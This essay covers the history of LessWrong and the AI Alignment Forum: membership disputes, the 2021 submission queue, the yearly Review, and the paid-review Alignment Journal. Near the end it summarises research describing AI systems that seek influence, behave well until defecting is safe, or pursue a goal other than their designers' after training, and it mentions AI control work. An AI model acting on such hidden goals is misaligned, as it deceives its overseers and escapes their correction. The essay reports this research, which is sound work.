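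The administrator replied that people usually became members by writing LessWrong comments that got promoted, by doing alignment work that the administrator already knew and thought was good, or by attending an event whose participants the team wanted as members. Only the first was open to someone the team had never heard of. The administrator expected to judge such a person by reading their comments on Forum posts and asking whether they were reliably worth promoting. The administrator found it hard to describe what made a comment helpful, so applicants still had little guidance on what to write.

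By August 2021 the AI Alignment Forum had put its membership standard in writing. Doing excellent professional work on alignment was not enough to qualify. The team was likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited about a person's writing. It explained that members could promote posts from LessWrong to the Forum, so one careless member could fill the Forum with weak posts.

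The 2018 and 2021 FAQs both give the number of members as about 50 to 100, a range wide enough that membership could have doubled in between. In 2018 the founders also estimated that about 50 to 100 people worked in the field, so the Forum could have admitted nearly all of them. By 2021, most of the people who had written for the Forum could not be members.

### Complaints about status and chance

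When the team announced the beta, one LessWrong user hated that the site now had an even more explicit ranking of its users. Only people whom moderators had approved got the Greek letter omega beside their scores and a vote that counted on the Forum. The user asked the team to at least hide this from everyone else, "rather than putting it in our face". The user could also see the appeal of LessWrong becoming a collection of special areas that readers could choose from, such as alignment, the philosophy of consciousness and effective altruism.

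Another commenter imagined letting all users create their own karma scores. The Forum would then be one filter among many, showing LessWrong posts written and rated by a particular group. This would have made the Forum's members look less like an official elite. Hiding the second score would have been much simpler, but it would have prevented LessWrong users from seeing what researchers thought of a post.

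In 2019 a user complained that promotion seemed haphazard. Only one of the user's posts, a comparison of decision theories, had reached the Forum. The user thought that three others, on deliberation, iterative approaches to alignment and coordination between AI projects, were more relevant. The user worried that visitors to the Forum would take the odd selection on the profile page as representative, and asked the team to explain how it chose posts, give authors more control, or remove everything it had copied.

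An administrator answered that only eight people could currently promote a non-member's post, although under the launch FAQ every member could do so. Ordinary members could promote comments and suggest posts. Graves usually handled the suggestions and had the final say. The eight included Garrabrant and Demski of MIRI and Shah of CHAI, so at least two of the four research organisations had someone helping to choose posts, though choosing posts is a smaller power than inviting members.

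The author still couldn't tell whether eight moderators had read a post and rejected it or had been too busy to notice it, though the administrator thought the latter was more likely. One of the eight admitted to promoting posts "pretty haphazardly" and said they might never have promoted one they hadn't known about before it was published. An author whose post wasn't promoted could therefore learn almost nothing from that about its quality.

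### Peter Hase's complaint

Hase was partway through a doctorate on interpretability. From August 2020 to April 2021, he and Owen Shen, a Forum member, wrote a review of the subject that summarized 70 recent papers. Hase applied for membership through the website twice in 2020 and again before they finished, but never got an answer. Shen also contacted a moderator on his behalf, and the moderator suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that it could be promoted to the Forum. They declined because Shen could post it on the Forum himself.

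Shen published the review and then had to make all the corrections and answer the comments on the Forum. The moderators had added Hase as a co-author, but a bug let only the first author reply. Habryka promised to fix it the same night. Hase had hoped the review would earn him membership, but a moderator told the pair that it wouldn't, that most of his LessWrong posts would probably reach the Forum anyway, and that nobody was really in charge of adding members. The team was too busy to look into it for a few weeks, so Hase wrote a public account.

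He said the affair hadn't troubled him much personally, but he objected that the Forum had been closed to newcomers for at least six months, apparently without its moderators seeing a problem. He feared how other AI researchers would react if they found out. Most of them already regarded work on the long-term dangers of AI as a fringe interest, and candidates for professorships kept it out of their job talks. He imagined having to tell a colleague that the field had a great forum, but that outsiders could contribute only by posting on a different site about rationality and hoping somebody would notice.

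Hase also feared for the field's reputation, because LessWrong prominently featured essays by Alexander, who had become a controversial figure in American cultural politics after coverage in the *New York Times*. If people came to see alignment as the cause of one political camp, as had happened with climate change, building support for it would be much harder. Habryka agreed that this was a real risk. The founders had discussed it with many people before the launch and decided the connection with LessWrong was worth it.

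### Was the Forum closed?

Habryka apologised for the experience and explained that the team had never intended to answer applications, which it kept as information for the next time it invited people. The form included a warning that the Forum accepted very few members and a recommendation to post on LessWrong. Still, Hase had submitted what looked like an application and could reasonably expect a reply.

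Some of the delay arose because Shen wrote to Pace on Facebook, and Pace, who was busy with other projects, treated the messages as a casual chat between friends. Habryka said that messages sent through the site's support button were usually answered within 24 hours. Hase had not realised that the button opened a chat, and Shen had hidden it years earlier and forgotten about it.

Habryka mainly argued that Hase had misunderstood membership, which he said was more like editing a journal than writing for one. Anyone could post on LessWrong, get an immediate response and perhaps reach the Forum within a day. He thought it was much harder to publish in a journal or join the conversation at a conference.

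When he was setting up the Forum, almost every researcher he spoke to refused to take part in an open one because they expected bad comments. He said the restriction was nearly the whole value of the site for them. He also thought a separate site would have failed for lack of users, as earlier alignment forums had, whereas many of the researchers he wanted were already reading LessWrong.

Hase accepted much of this but thought that he and Habryka were using "closed" in different senses. Habryka meant that readers saw only carefully chosen work, while Hase meant that a stranger had no way to take part directly. Hase considered academic publishing open by that standard, because anyone can submit a paper and, if it is accepted, go to the conference and discuss it. An author on LessWrong could only wait and hope for a post to be promoted to the Forum. He had found it easier to get a safety paper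 into an AI conference than to get his review onto the Forum.

Shah thought that the Forum was unusually open if compared to researchers' conversations at a conference, which are usually private, but would look closed if compared to the published proceedings. He thought the second comparison fit Hase's review, which was very close to an academic survey article. After reading the discussion, Shah agreed with Habryka that outsiders could write for the Forum more easily than for academic venues. He had not believed this before because he had never thought of a LessWrong post as a submission to the Forum.

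This supports Hase's complaint better than anything in his own story. Shah had written one of the Forum's three launch sequences and had been among the eight people who could promote posts. If he did not know that posting on LessWrong counted as submitting, an academic visiting for the first time was unlikely to work it out. Another regular user had not known that LessWrong comments were ever promoted. A third, who had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, was surprised to hear Habryka describe members as curators. Habryka replied that a few members did nearly all the promoting.

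The site also misled visitors. Anyone who wasn't logged in saw a comment box with a submit button. If they wrote a comment, pressed the button and then logged in to an account without membership, the box and their text disappeared. Habryka called this a bug and promised to fix it. Some users thought confused visitors should read the FAQ, which was always on the front page. One member said they had never noticed it, and thought a good site would explain its rules when someone tried to comment.

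One of the system's designers thought it clearly wasn't working. The designers had expected to keep membership standards high, which would make them hard to explain, and to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. This designer now leaned towards Hase's kind of openness but did not know how to provide it without much more work. Moving slowly still seemed wise, since it is easier to open a forum than to shut people out after its quality has declined.

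### Trials, queues and explanations

Hase suggested trial memberships. Habryka had considered them before the launch, and almost everyone he asked expected people to be angry if their trial ended without an offer. He recalled feeling this way after internships, even when the employer had told him from the start that a job was unlikely. Hase replied that outsiders might distrust a community that refused to hold trials, and wonder whether it wanted to grow.

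He also proposed a separate channel on the Forum where new people could post and members could pick out the best work. Outsiders would then not have had to use LessWrong. Habryka said that his team was too small to run the sites separately, but he was willing to reconsider if he could hire people to work only on the Forum.

They disagreed most sharply about feedback. Hase wanted authors to be able to request promotion and learn why a moderator had refused. Habryka estimated that explaining every decision would take two or three people working full-time. Accepting and rejecting work without explanation would take less work, but he expected it to make authors angrier. Hase thought that even one sentence would help, provided the team promised no more. He argued that anyone who resented a one-sentence reason would surely resent getting no reason even more.

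Habryka's better argument against an ordinary submission queue was that an author might spend dozens of hours on a post before finding out that nobody would publish it. An author who posted on LessWrong first got readers and comments whatever the Forum decided. But he recognised that this did not help someone like Hase, who saw little value in a LessWrong post. Such an author did all the work in advance and had even less certainty than with a journal.

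Hase asked whether his record was good enough for membership. Habryka said the team had discussed it and decided not to admit him for now, and that Hase would need more highly relevant papers or excellent references. Habryka added that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability. Researchers could publish that work in ordinary computer science venues, so much of it happened where the moderators weren't looking. He had recently come to think the subject was more important, and thought he might later feel silly about having turned Hase down.

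That concession weakens the case for leaving membership to the moderators' judgement. People who know one part of a field well can usually recognise good work in that part, but may not realise how much good work they miss in other parts. The 2018 plan to have moderators from four research organisations was partly a remedy for this.

### The rules since August 2021

Before the discussion ended, Habryka sketched a compromise, and the team adopted most of it in August 2021. Non-members can now submit posts and comments on the Forum itself. A submission appears immediately on LessWrong, where its author can edit it and anyone can respond. It also enters a review queue, and administrators decide within three days whether to accept it on the Forum. If they reject it, they give a reason of at least one sentence. They can consider the reaction on LessWrong, and they think a post is likely to fit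 if several Forum members are already discussing it.

One user suggested letting Forum members work through the queue together, as users of the programming site Stack Overflow do. Habryka wanted his team to do the job for a few months first, to see what problems came up.

The new queue dealt with Hase's complaints about silence and waiting. An author knew where to submit, when to expect a decision and that a rejection would come with some explanation. It also required much less work than Habryka's estimate of two or three full-time staff, which had assumed feedback on every piece of content. He was then getting one or two requests for promotion a month and thought he could handle ten times as many. Even 20 a month would mean writing about one short explanation per working day.

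Other objections remained. The team still published every submission on LessWrong, so an academic who did not want to appear there could not use the queue. The FAQ described the membership standard more clearly but did not give the acceptance rate or the examples of a sufficient record that Hase had asked for. The team offered no trials and still expected membership to grow slowly. A non-member in a fast conversation might have to wait up to three days for each comment to reach the Forum, unless the conversation was about their own promoted work.

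The 2021 FAQ also mentions an independent board that oversees major decisions about the Forum. Its members include representatives of the main alignment organisations and some independent people, but the FAQ does not name them or define a major decision. Decisions about individual memberships do not seem to count as major, since Habryka described the decision on Hase as the team's own.

People submitting to the AI Alignment Forum see a notice, *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, that repeats the three-day limit and the one-sentence explanation. This puts the rules where newcomers will see them, as several people in the 2021 discussion had wanted. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind both sites, still listed the Forum among its projects in its December 2025 fundraising appeal, but the FAQ's estimate of 50 to 100 members dates from August 2021.

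Researchers who want a more conventional route have also been able to submit to a new journal for the field since 22 October 2026, when MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open for submissions. The journal pays its reviewers, credits them and publishes summaries of their reviews. Authors can expect much more than one sentence of feedback, because the journal pays for the labour that Habryka's team could not spare.

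## Whether the sites raised research standards

The Forum's founders expected an online forum to review research faster and more comprehensively than a journal could. But nobody on LessWrong or the Forum has a duty to review anything, and most of the scrutiny a post gets comes in the few days before it drops down the page.

### What votes and comments check

Readers can vote in a second without explaining why. A high score may mean that they checked an argument and found it sound, or that they liked the conclusion or the title, as the trouble with clickbait in the 2024 recommendations suggested.

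Some comments on alignment posts amount to full technical reviews. Shah said he had written several within about six months, in the thread under *Review AI Alignment posts*, a team member's call for reviews of posts from 2021. He still thought that commenters on both sites were not very good at engaging with details, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper.

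Another commenter divided reviewing into two questions, whether the research is worth doing and whether its details are right. People on the two sites discussed the first question a lot and the second much less. Shah replied that academic reviewers usually settle the first question quickly, by checking that a paper is new and addresses a problem their field already considers important. Alignment researchers find this harder because they disagree about which problems matter. Suppose a post describes a way to make a language model more truthful and reports three experiments. A reader who thinks the method would fail on a far more capable system will probably say so, and commenters may debate that for weeks without anyone checking the experiments.

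Much of the detailed reviewing happens in private. Shah often gave authors feedback on their papers, but he estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. A member of the LessWrong team noted that some posts had received a detailed review in a private Google document before they appeared. An author may therefore have had excellent criticism that readers never see, even though, as Shah said, a good detailed review helps readers judge how far to trust the evidence.

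Some researchers thought that private feedback and the Forum together worked well enough. A commenter who had helped with an attempt to modify OpenReview, a website that conferences use to review papers, doubted this. The commenter argued that authors probably ask for less criticism from people who think differently than they need, because it is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use, and that reviewers have little reason to offer it.

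### The case against forum posts as research

The harshest critic in the same thread thought LessWrong was probably worse for AI safety research than ordinary academic publishing. Academic papers gain readers slowly as other papers cite them, whereas most forum posts get all their readers within days or weeks. No one expects established researchers to review the work of novices. Commenters often pick on a small point and lose sight of the rest of the post in the argument that follows.

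The critic also complained that posts on LessWrong and the Forum, even those that propose new theories, often cite almost no earlier work, which would be unthinkable in a physics or biology paper. The posts that do give references may cite only other posts on the two sites. Academics who come across such a post can't easily tell which of its ideas are new or how those ideas relate to the literature they know. Yudkowsky had admitted to a similar fault in the Sequences, so the habit goes back to LessWrong's beginning.

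The critic wanted the Forum to show any post about AI that its author labelled as research, and to rank these posts by formal reviews and links from later posts instead of karma. The critic admitted to a personal grievance, having written posts that never reached the Forum. A team member replied that he had neglected the Forum's design for quite a while and also thought things weren't working that well, though his main criticisms were probably different.

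Links from later posts would take longer to collect than votes and be harder to give carelessly. But they would also favour posts that many people dispute, and the critic made an exception for controversial claims by famous authors. A formal review gives readers more information than votes or links, but only if someone agrees to write one.

Loose standards have a reasonable defence. The team member who issued the call had hesitated to create an official review process because alignment researchers have no settled methods, which makes it hard to agree on what good work looks like. Some ideas need informal discussion before anyone can state them precisely enough to check. This justifies publishing vague ideas, but authors should still cite the people who had them first.

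Academic venues also had problems. The commenter who knew OpenReview said that four months counted as a fast review, that few reviewers understood alignment, and that many put in little effort. Many alignment researchers had also never learned to write papers that machine-learning conferences accept, a skill doctoral students spend much of their first year or two learning. Another user linked several articles that blame peer review for much of what is wrong with science, but admitted to searching for articles with that conclusion.

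### The yearly Review

LessWrong's main attempt at more careful judgement is a yearly Review, in which users reassess posts a year or more after publication. The first Review covered posts from 2018. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the team's invitation to review posts from 2024, explains why the site needs one. Mathematicians can check proofs, and some physicists can run an experiment that rules out a whole class of theories, but most claims on LessWrong can't be tested in these ways. Even good machine-learning experiments may reveal little about the question that motivated them, such as whether AI will kill everyone. The least users can do is reread the posts that excited them and check whether they still make sense.

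The Review has three phases. Users first nominate posts by voting for them, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. They then spend a month writing reviews, which are special comments on the posts. The team asks for specific evidence, such as how many people the reviewer has sent the post to and what it helped them understand, or what misunderstanding it caused. In the last phase, users vote again on posts with at least one review.

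Each voter has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, a vote of strength 4 costs 10 and a vote of strength 9 costs 45, which fits the formula

cost = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

where *n* is the strength of the vote. Every additional unit of strength costs one point more than the last, so a voter can give a 9 to only 11 posts but a 4 to 50. If someone spends more than 500 points, the software scales down all their votes. In the two most recent Reviews the team also multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power. A 4 from a user with 10,000 karma therefore counts as 36, and a 4 from a user with 100 karma counts as 12.

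One user objected that 500 points were too many. Someone who gives ten posts a 4 and another twenty a 1 uses only 120 points and has less influence than a very active reader who can use all 500. The user expected to raise some votes just to avoid wasting points. Very active readers also tend to have more karma, so the two rules favour many of the same people.

Counting only the votes of high-karma users may change the results less than one would expect. In the first Review, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. In the second, the team compared the high-karma users' ranking with that of all voters and found no major differences near the top. In the third, the two rankings had almost the same top ten but different winners. Voters as a whole put microCOVID.org, a tool for estimating the risk of catching the coronavirus, first. Someone suggested that the high-karma users had a stronger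 preference for technical posts about alignment.

*Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* give these figures for participation:

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
| Collected as the year's best | 50 | 50 |

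About 4% of the posts from 2024 had both a review and a positive vote total. Most of the others probably didn't need a review, but even among nominated posts, only 29% had both. Of the 363 people who voted that year, 135 cast six or more votes. The team received 227 reviews of posts from 2022 and gave prizes to 31 of those reviews, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*.

The team used the results of early Reviews to choose posts for printed books. In February 2024 it put the top 50 posts from every Review on a single page, which *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) describes as six online "books". Two of these are about AI, one on strategy and one on technical safety. The Review has come closer than anything else on the site to fulfilling Habryka's hope that good new posts would join a lasting canon.

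The Review is less good at finding mistakes. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* compared it to the Wason selection task, a psychological puzzle in which people asked to test a rule look for examples that fit it and neglect those that could disprove it. The commenter wanted an "anti-review" to find popular posts that had turned out to be wrong or hopelessly confused, but admitted that it might be socially unpleasant. Someone replied that one could simply list the posts with high karma and poor results in the Review. Such a list would show which posts had gone out of fashion but would miss the mistakes that readers still believe.

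The rules also discourage criticism. A post can't reach the final vote without a review, so the first person to review it helps it qualify, even if the review is negative. Critics therefore have a reason to wait until someone who likes the post has reviewed it. One user suggested that negative reviews should not count towards qualification. A team member pointed out that any new review also brings the post back to the frontpage, where people who like it may see it and vote for it.

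Critics get some lasting benefit from writing a review, because the site shows the review's opening line when it features the post, provided the review has earned at least 10 karma. One of the leading posts from 2023 was about AI control, research on how to prevent an AI system from doing harm even if it is working against its developers. People who skim the list of winners see John Wentworth's objection next to that post. But reviews may not change many votes. The organiser who announced the 2024 results said that few reviews had influenced their own votes.

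### Attempts to review alignment research

The team member who called for reviews of alignment posts had heard many researchers say they wanted a proper review process. LessWrong already had the software, and many active alignment researchers voted in its annual Review, so he proposed using the Review as a trial. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. He expected people to read the leading posts for years and perhaps base new research on them.

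He named Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, among those who had asked for such a process. Both answered that they were not enthusiastic about it. Shah thought much of the work was conceptually confused or stated its conclusions without arguing for them. He said reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix this, and he didn't expect that to happen.

Someone objected that reviewers need not be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah agreed that he had overstated his argument but still predicted that reviewers would miss the problems. A member of the team thought it self-defeating to complain about the quality of research while refusing to review it. He suggested that busy researchers could start with work they thought promising, and that even one thoughtful review would help. He also imagined a journal-like collection of the most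 popular posts, with short dissents from other researchers. Shah replied that everyone already knew the field was divided, though he saw some value in marking which technical claims were disputed.

A team member thought a detailed check of a post was probably most useful soon after publication, before people had built on the work, and that two years later it made more sense to ask what the post had contributed. By that reasoning, the yearly Review comes too late to replace the detailed report an academic author would get before publication.

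An earlier discussion had raised the more basic problem of who would take part. One proposal would have given CHAI, MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind equal numbers of votes to divide among their staff. A researcher who knew several of these groups thought most of their members would consider the review a waste of time. Those members disagreed with the people around MIRI about how to publish, what counts as good work and whether theory or experiment teaches more.

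The only argument the researcher thought might persuade them to take part was that, if they stayed away, voters would judge their work by the standards of MIRI and the rationalists, and newcomers would misunderstand it for good. The researcher thought this had already happened to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a CHAI model in which a machine learns what a person wants while helping them. That argument seemed a bad basis for a review. The equal votes would not have helped much either, because the few people at each organisation who cared enough to vote were closer to MIRI's outlook than most of their colleagues.

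This objection is harder to answer than complaints about the voting formula. A forum can publish work from several schools of thought even if they agree on nothing, but to rank that work it needs judges whom all of them accept.

### The Alignment Journal

The commenter who knew OpenReview had also been considering a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and finish the first round of reviews within another two weeks. The harsh critic wanted to spend the money on reviews for LessWrong and the Forum instead, because another venue would divide people's attention. Others had proposed journals or conferences before, but everyone had been too busy to start one.

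In March 2026 Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, and Jess Riedel announced that they were starting the Alignment Journal. They argued that fields get too little reviewing because it benefits everyone but brings the individual reviewer little reward. Forums spread work quickly, but they don't certify its quality in a way that outsiders recognise, and fashion influences which work gets attention.

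The Alignment Journal's founders went further in the plan they published in April. They wrote that online posts often get no deep expert review unless they are among the most popular. Universities treat forum comments as informal, so an expert earns no professional credit for a good one. The founders were almost as critical of other venues, writing that traditional journals are slow and lack expertise in the alignment literature, and that machine-learning conferences rush their reviewers and reward short-term gains in performance. But conferences have made some room for alignment. AAAI, a large AI conference, had a special track for alignment papers in 2025.

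The founders tried part of their scheme on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a public summary, which came to about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to the authors afterwards. The conference deadline may explain why the first reports were prompt, so the trial is weak evidence that payment makes reviewers faster. The founders had not yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of the arrangement.

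For the journal itself, the founders suggested a starting rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, one week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders thought an average of about $3,000 a paper was reasonable, since they put the cost of producing a typical American research paper at between $50,000 and $200,000. They also warned that payment might make people less willing to review out of goodwill, or tempt editors to favour their friends.

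The Alignment Journal differs most clearly from both forums and ordinary journals in that it prints a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper beside the author's own abstract. Ordinary journals usually reduce weeks of confidential discussion to a decision to accept or reject. A forum publishes the whole discussion, so a reader may have to follow a long argument to learn that the participants resolved it.

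One of the ODYSSEY summaries covers a paper in which Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, asks when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would trust itself enough not to rewrite its own rules. He says in the abstract that earlier proofs relied on strong assumptions and that he offers a new attempt. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, praised the paper's definition of a fair decision problem but warned that its theorems also rely on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent recognise one another. He added that the proofs might disappoint readers hoping for new mathematics. Readers can't learn any of this from a karma score, and they might miss it in a comment thirty places down a thread.

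Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its author, and the journal normally names them if it accepts the paper. The founders expected this to make the discussion more honest than a public one. Authors and reviewers may use AI freely as long as they take responsibility for the result, a far more permissive policy than LessWrong's.

The people behind the journal disagree with the 2018 founders' claim that a forum could review work more comprehensively, and they know the Forum well. Christiano, who wrote one of the Forum's three launch sequences, is an adviser to the journal. Its eight senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate who was the most prominent reviewer in LessWrong's 2024 Review. Although their judgement isn't a measurement, it agrees with what Shah and others had said years earlier.

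In other ways the journal builds on the Forum. Its founders planned to announce papers under review there and let any researcher volunteer to review one, because people read more carefully when a subject interests them. The journal also leaves much writing to the Forum. The rules that MacKinlay and colleagues published in September 2026 require a paper to make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Before review, editors reject most benchmark papers, research agendas without a strong technical contribution and surveys "without deep synthesis". The survey of interpretability that Hase and Shen struggled to publish in 2021 might have failed that last rule.

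The journal may do better than the Review at bringing rival schools of thought together. Its senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who works on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which the researcher had cited as a theory harmed by MIRI's standards. He and Kosoy share authority over what the journal accepts. The board also includes specialists in neuroscience, statistics and philosophy.

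It is too early to know whether payment will attract enough reviewers. The Alignment Journal's founders had hoped to take the first papers in April at the earliest, but they began inviting authors in September and opened to everyone on 22 October. At that point the journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total but had three, and two of the papers had none. Next to each paper was a button for readers to nominate themselves as reviewers.

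## How laboratory and independent researchers came to use the sites

While the Alignment Journal was still short of reviewers, LessWrong was receiving more writing than its readers could keep up with. By then, LessWrong's contributors included employees of the leading AI companies and independent researchers working full-time on alignment.

### How far activity grew

Activity on LessWrong grew four- or fivefold on almost every measure between 2017 and 2024, according to Habryka's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). Because the site was nearly deserted in 2017, it is more informative that activity also reached about twice the old site's peak. Habryka counted roughly 30,000 additional posts and 100,000 additional comments. The posts total about 50 million words, as do the comments. An outside evaluator, Nuño Sempere, had already concluded in 2021 that the community had recovered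 from its decline, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on LessWrong.

Many of the measures peaked in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Yudkowsky had published two widely read warnings, the essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" and his article in *Time*. The number of new posts then fell by almost a quarter in 2024.

Traffic rose again in 2025. Google Analytics counted 4.2 million users and 22 million pageviews, or about 60,000 pageviews a day. The old site had averaged 18,000 a day. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how LessWrong's users discuss AI risk, cites an estimate of 1.7 million visits a month from the analytics company Similarweb. If both figures are right, the average visit included little more than one pageview.

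Some of these visitors came because chatbots recommended the site. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, noticed that many rejected authors believed their chatbot had become conscious and had used it to write up the evidence. In *Raemon's Shortform*, he describes spending 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such material, and all of them suggested LessWrong. Submissions more than tripled in 2025, but many broke the rules on AI-generated text, so submission counts are a poor measure of research.

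The number of published posts is a better measure. Users published 748 in November 2025, compared with about 400 a month in 2024. Participants in Inkhaven, a Berkeley residency that 41 writers paid to attend and where they published something every day, wrote 212 of the November posts. Without those, the total was still a third above the 2024 average. The pace continued after the residency ended. Over about 47 hours in late February 2026, users published 50 posts, nearly twice the daily rate of 2024.

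The share of posts about AI also rose. The team's post *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) reports that in 2021 none of the site's core topics accounted for more than 30% of posts. In April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply while the other topics stayed level, and AI posts soon often filled almost the whole frontpage. Of the 50 posts from two days in February 2026, 26 had titles that were plainly about AI. AI's share was probably around half by then, though two days is a small sample and titles don't always show a post's subject.

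The team worried that people with other interests would leave, and that newcomers would discuss AI without learning the habits of reasoning the site existed to teach. It made a selection from the Sequences short enough to read in a weekend, and paid for a polished version of the Center for Applied Rationality's handbook. It also automated the display of older sequences on the frontpage, which staff had kept forgetting to change by hand since 2017. Several people asked why the team didn't just move all the AI posts to the Forum. The team answered that the Forum was for a small selection of especially good work, and that many LessWrong users were thinking about AI wherever they posted.

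The AI Alignment Forum had reached 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by August 2021. Its FAQ from that month says members worked at or with the research groups the founders had named in 2018, as well as others such as the Alignment Research Center and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The list doesn't include Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded earlier that year.

### What brought researchers in

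The three launch sequences gave newcomers somewhere to start. Habryka estimated that an outsider in 2017 needed more than 200 hours with the public material before they could contribute to alignment research, if they could at all, and that by 2020 this had fallen to 20 to 30 hours. Shah, by then at DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the Forum had improved the field's teaching material "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". John Wentworth, who became one of the best-known independent researchers, said *Embedded Agency* was the first thing he had read on alignment that seemed to address the right questions. A donor who reviewed the year's research in December 2018 found it very intuitive but thought little of it would be new to anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers, so it seems to have mattered mainly as an introduction.

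Most of this evidence comes from people who stayed in the field, and the sequences can't explain why the largest increase came more than three years after they began. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* offers other reasons for the jump in April 2022. Yudkowsky had just published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", in which he treated humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI as very poor. Google and OpenAI had announced the impressive new systems PaLM and DALL-E 2. Training programmes such as SERI MATS and Refine were also starting to produce full-time researchers. Wentworth said he wouldn't be surprised if most people who entered the field in the following year did so mainly because of Yudkowsky's post, but he based this on occasional conversations. These events all happened within a few months, so nobody can separate their effects with much confidence.

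The sites also attracted researchers because the people whose work they discussed might reply. In 2018 Alex Zhu, an independent researcher, wrote a long list of questions and answers about Christiano's research programme, and Yudkowsky responded in public. Evan Hubinger, later of Anthropic, said that Zhu's post first made him feel he understood the whole programme, and that it was a major reason he came to work on it. Habryka argued that without the Forum, Zhu might have put in the same effort to understand Christiano, but other researchers would not have seen the result or Yudkowsky's answer.

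Authors can't count on this kind of response. The 50 posts from February 2026 had 325 comments when the list was compiled. Two posts about Anthropic's work, both by its employees, had 135 of them, while 16 posts had none. In 2023 a user who wasn't a Forum member complained that decent posts about AI were getting lost in the noise on LessWrong, and listed several that deserved more votes. Another user replied that there had been so many bad posts lately that they skimmed more and read fewer new authors. Authors whom readers already know get quick answers from the shared audience, but unknown authors have a harder time getting noticed as the number of posts grows.

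Newsletters could help by picking out work that people had missed. The best known was Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research each week and gave his opinion of it. He sent the first issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient, and had 889 subscribers a year later, according to *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). By his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* there were 2,443. But the share of subscribers who opened an issue had fallen from just over 50% to 39%, and the share who clicked on a link from 10–15% to 4%.

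If both rates are shares of all subscribers, the number of people opening an issue and seeing its summaries of new work roughly doubled, from about 450 to 950, while the number clicking through to the work itself stayed at roughly 100. By May 2022 the newsletter had just over 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, so its growth had slowed just as the number of posts about AI began to rise quickly.

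The last cause was that funders and employers want evidence that applicants know what they're doing, and someone without a degree or a job in the field can supply it by publishing posts. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth describes how this worked for him at 29. He published most of his work on LessWrong and the Forum, chose his own research questions, and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day to write, and he got an answer about a month later.

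Another researcher took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019, hoping only to eventually write helpful comments on other people's posts. By June 2020 they were looking for money to do it full-time, and independent work was the only option because they didn't want to move to another city.

Posts on the Forum were especially useful as credentials. The team noted that researchers could send a colleague a Forum link without explaining the odd subjects that appeared alongside the same post on LessWrong. This advantage went mostly to existing members and people whose work members had promoted.

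Publishing for credentials also has drawbacks. One would-be researcher pointed out that many ideas about alignment could also help companies build more powerful AI, so the people most careful about this would have the least published work to show funders. And few people can afford to start. A software engineer with three children, living in a remote area, wrote under *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* that he was sure he was clever enough for the work. But he would be starting from scratch, and he doubted that any funder would match his salary and let him stay where he was. Earlier in the thread, someone had told another reader, who had no technical background, that Open Philanthropy and FTX had more money than they could find uses for. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022.

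### Where particular posts went

Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) is the clearest example Habryka gives of influential work that existed only because the Forum did. Christiano had his own blog on alignment but published this essay only on the Forum. It describes two routes to AI catastrophe, both slower than the sudden takeover by one system found in many earlier accounts. In the first, people hand more and more decisions to systems that optimise what is easy to measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profits, until people can no longer steer towards what they care about. In the second, training happens to favour systems that seek influence, which behave well until some shock makes it safe for them to stop.

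By 2021 the essay was among the Forum's most upvoted posts, and other authors were writing their own failure stories. Andrew Critch of CHAI borrowed its title for "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), in which no single system causes the failure. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, made everyone he mentored study Critch's post even though he found most such scenarios unconvincing.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, came out both as a paper and as a series of posts. It deals with the possibility that training produces an AI system with its own goal, different from the one its designers trained it on. The usual comparison is to evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet people want food, company and sex, and many use contraception. An AI system with its own goal could similarly score perfectly in training and then pursue something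 other than its designers' goal once its circumstances changed.

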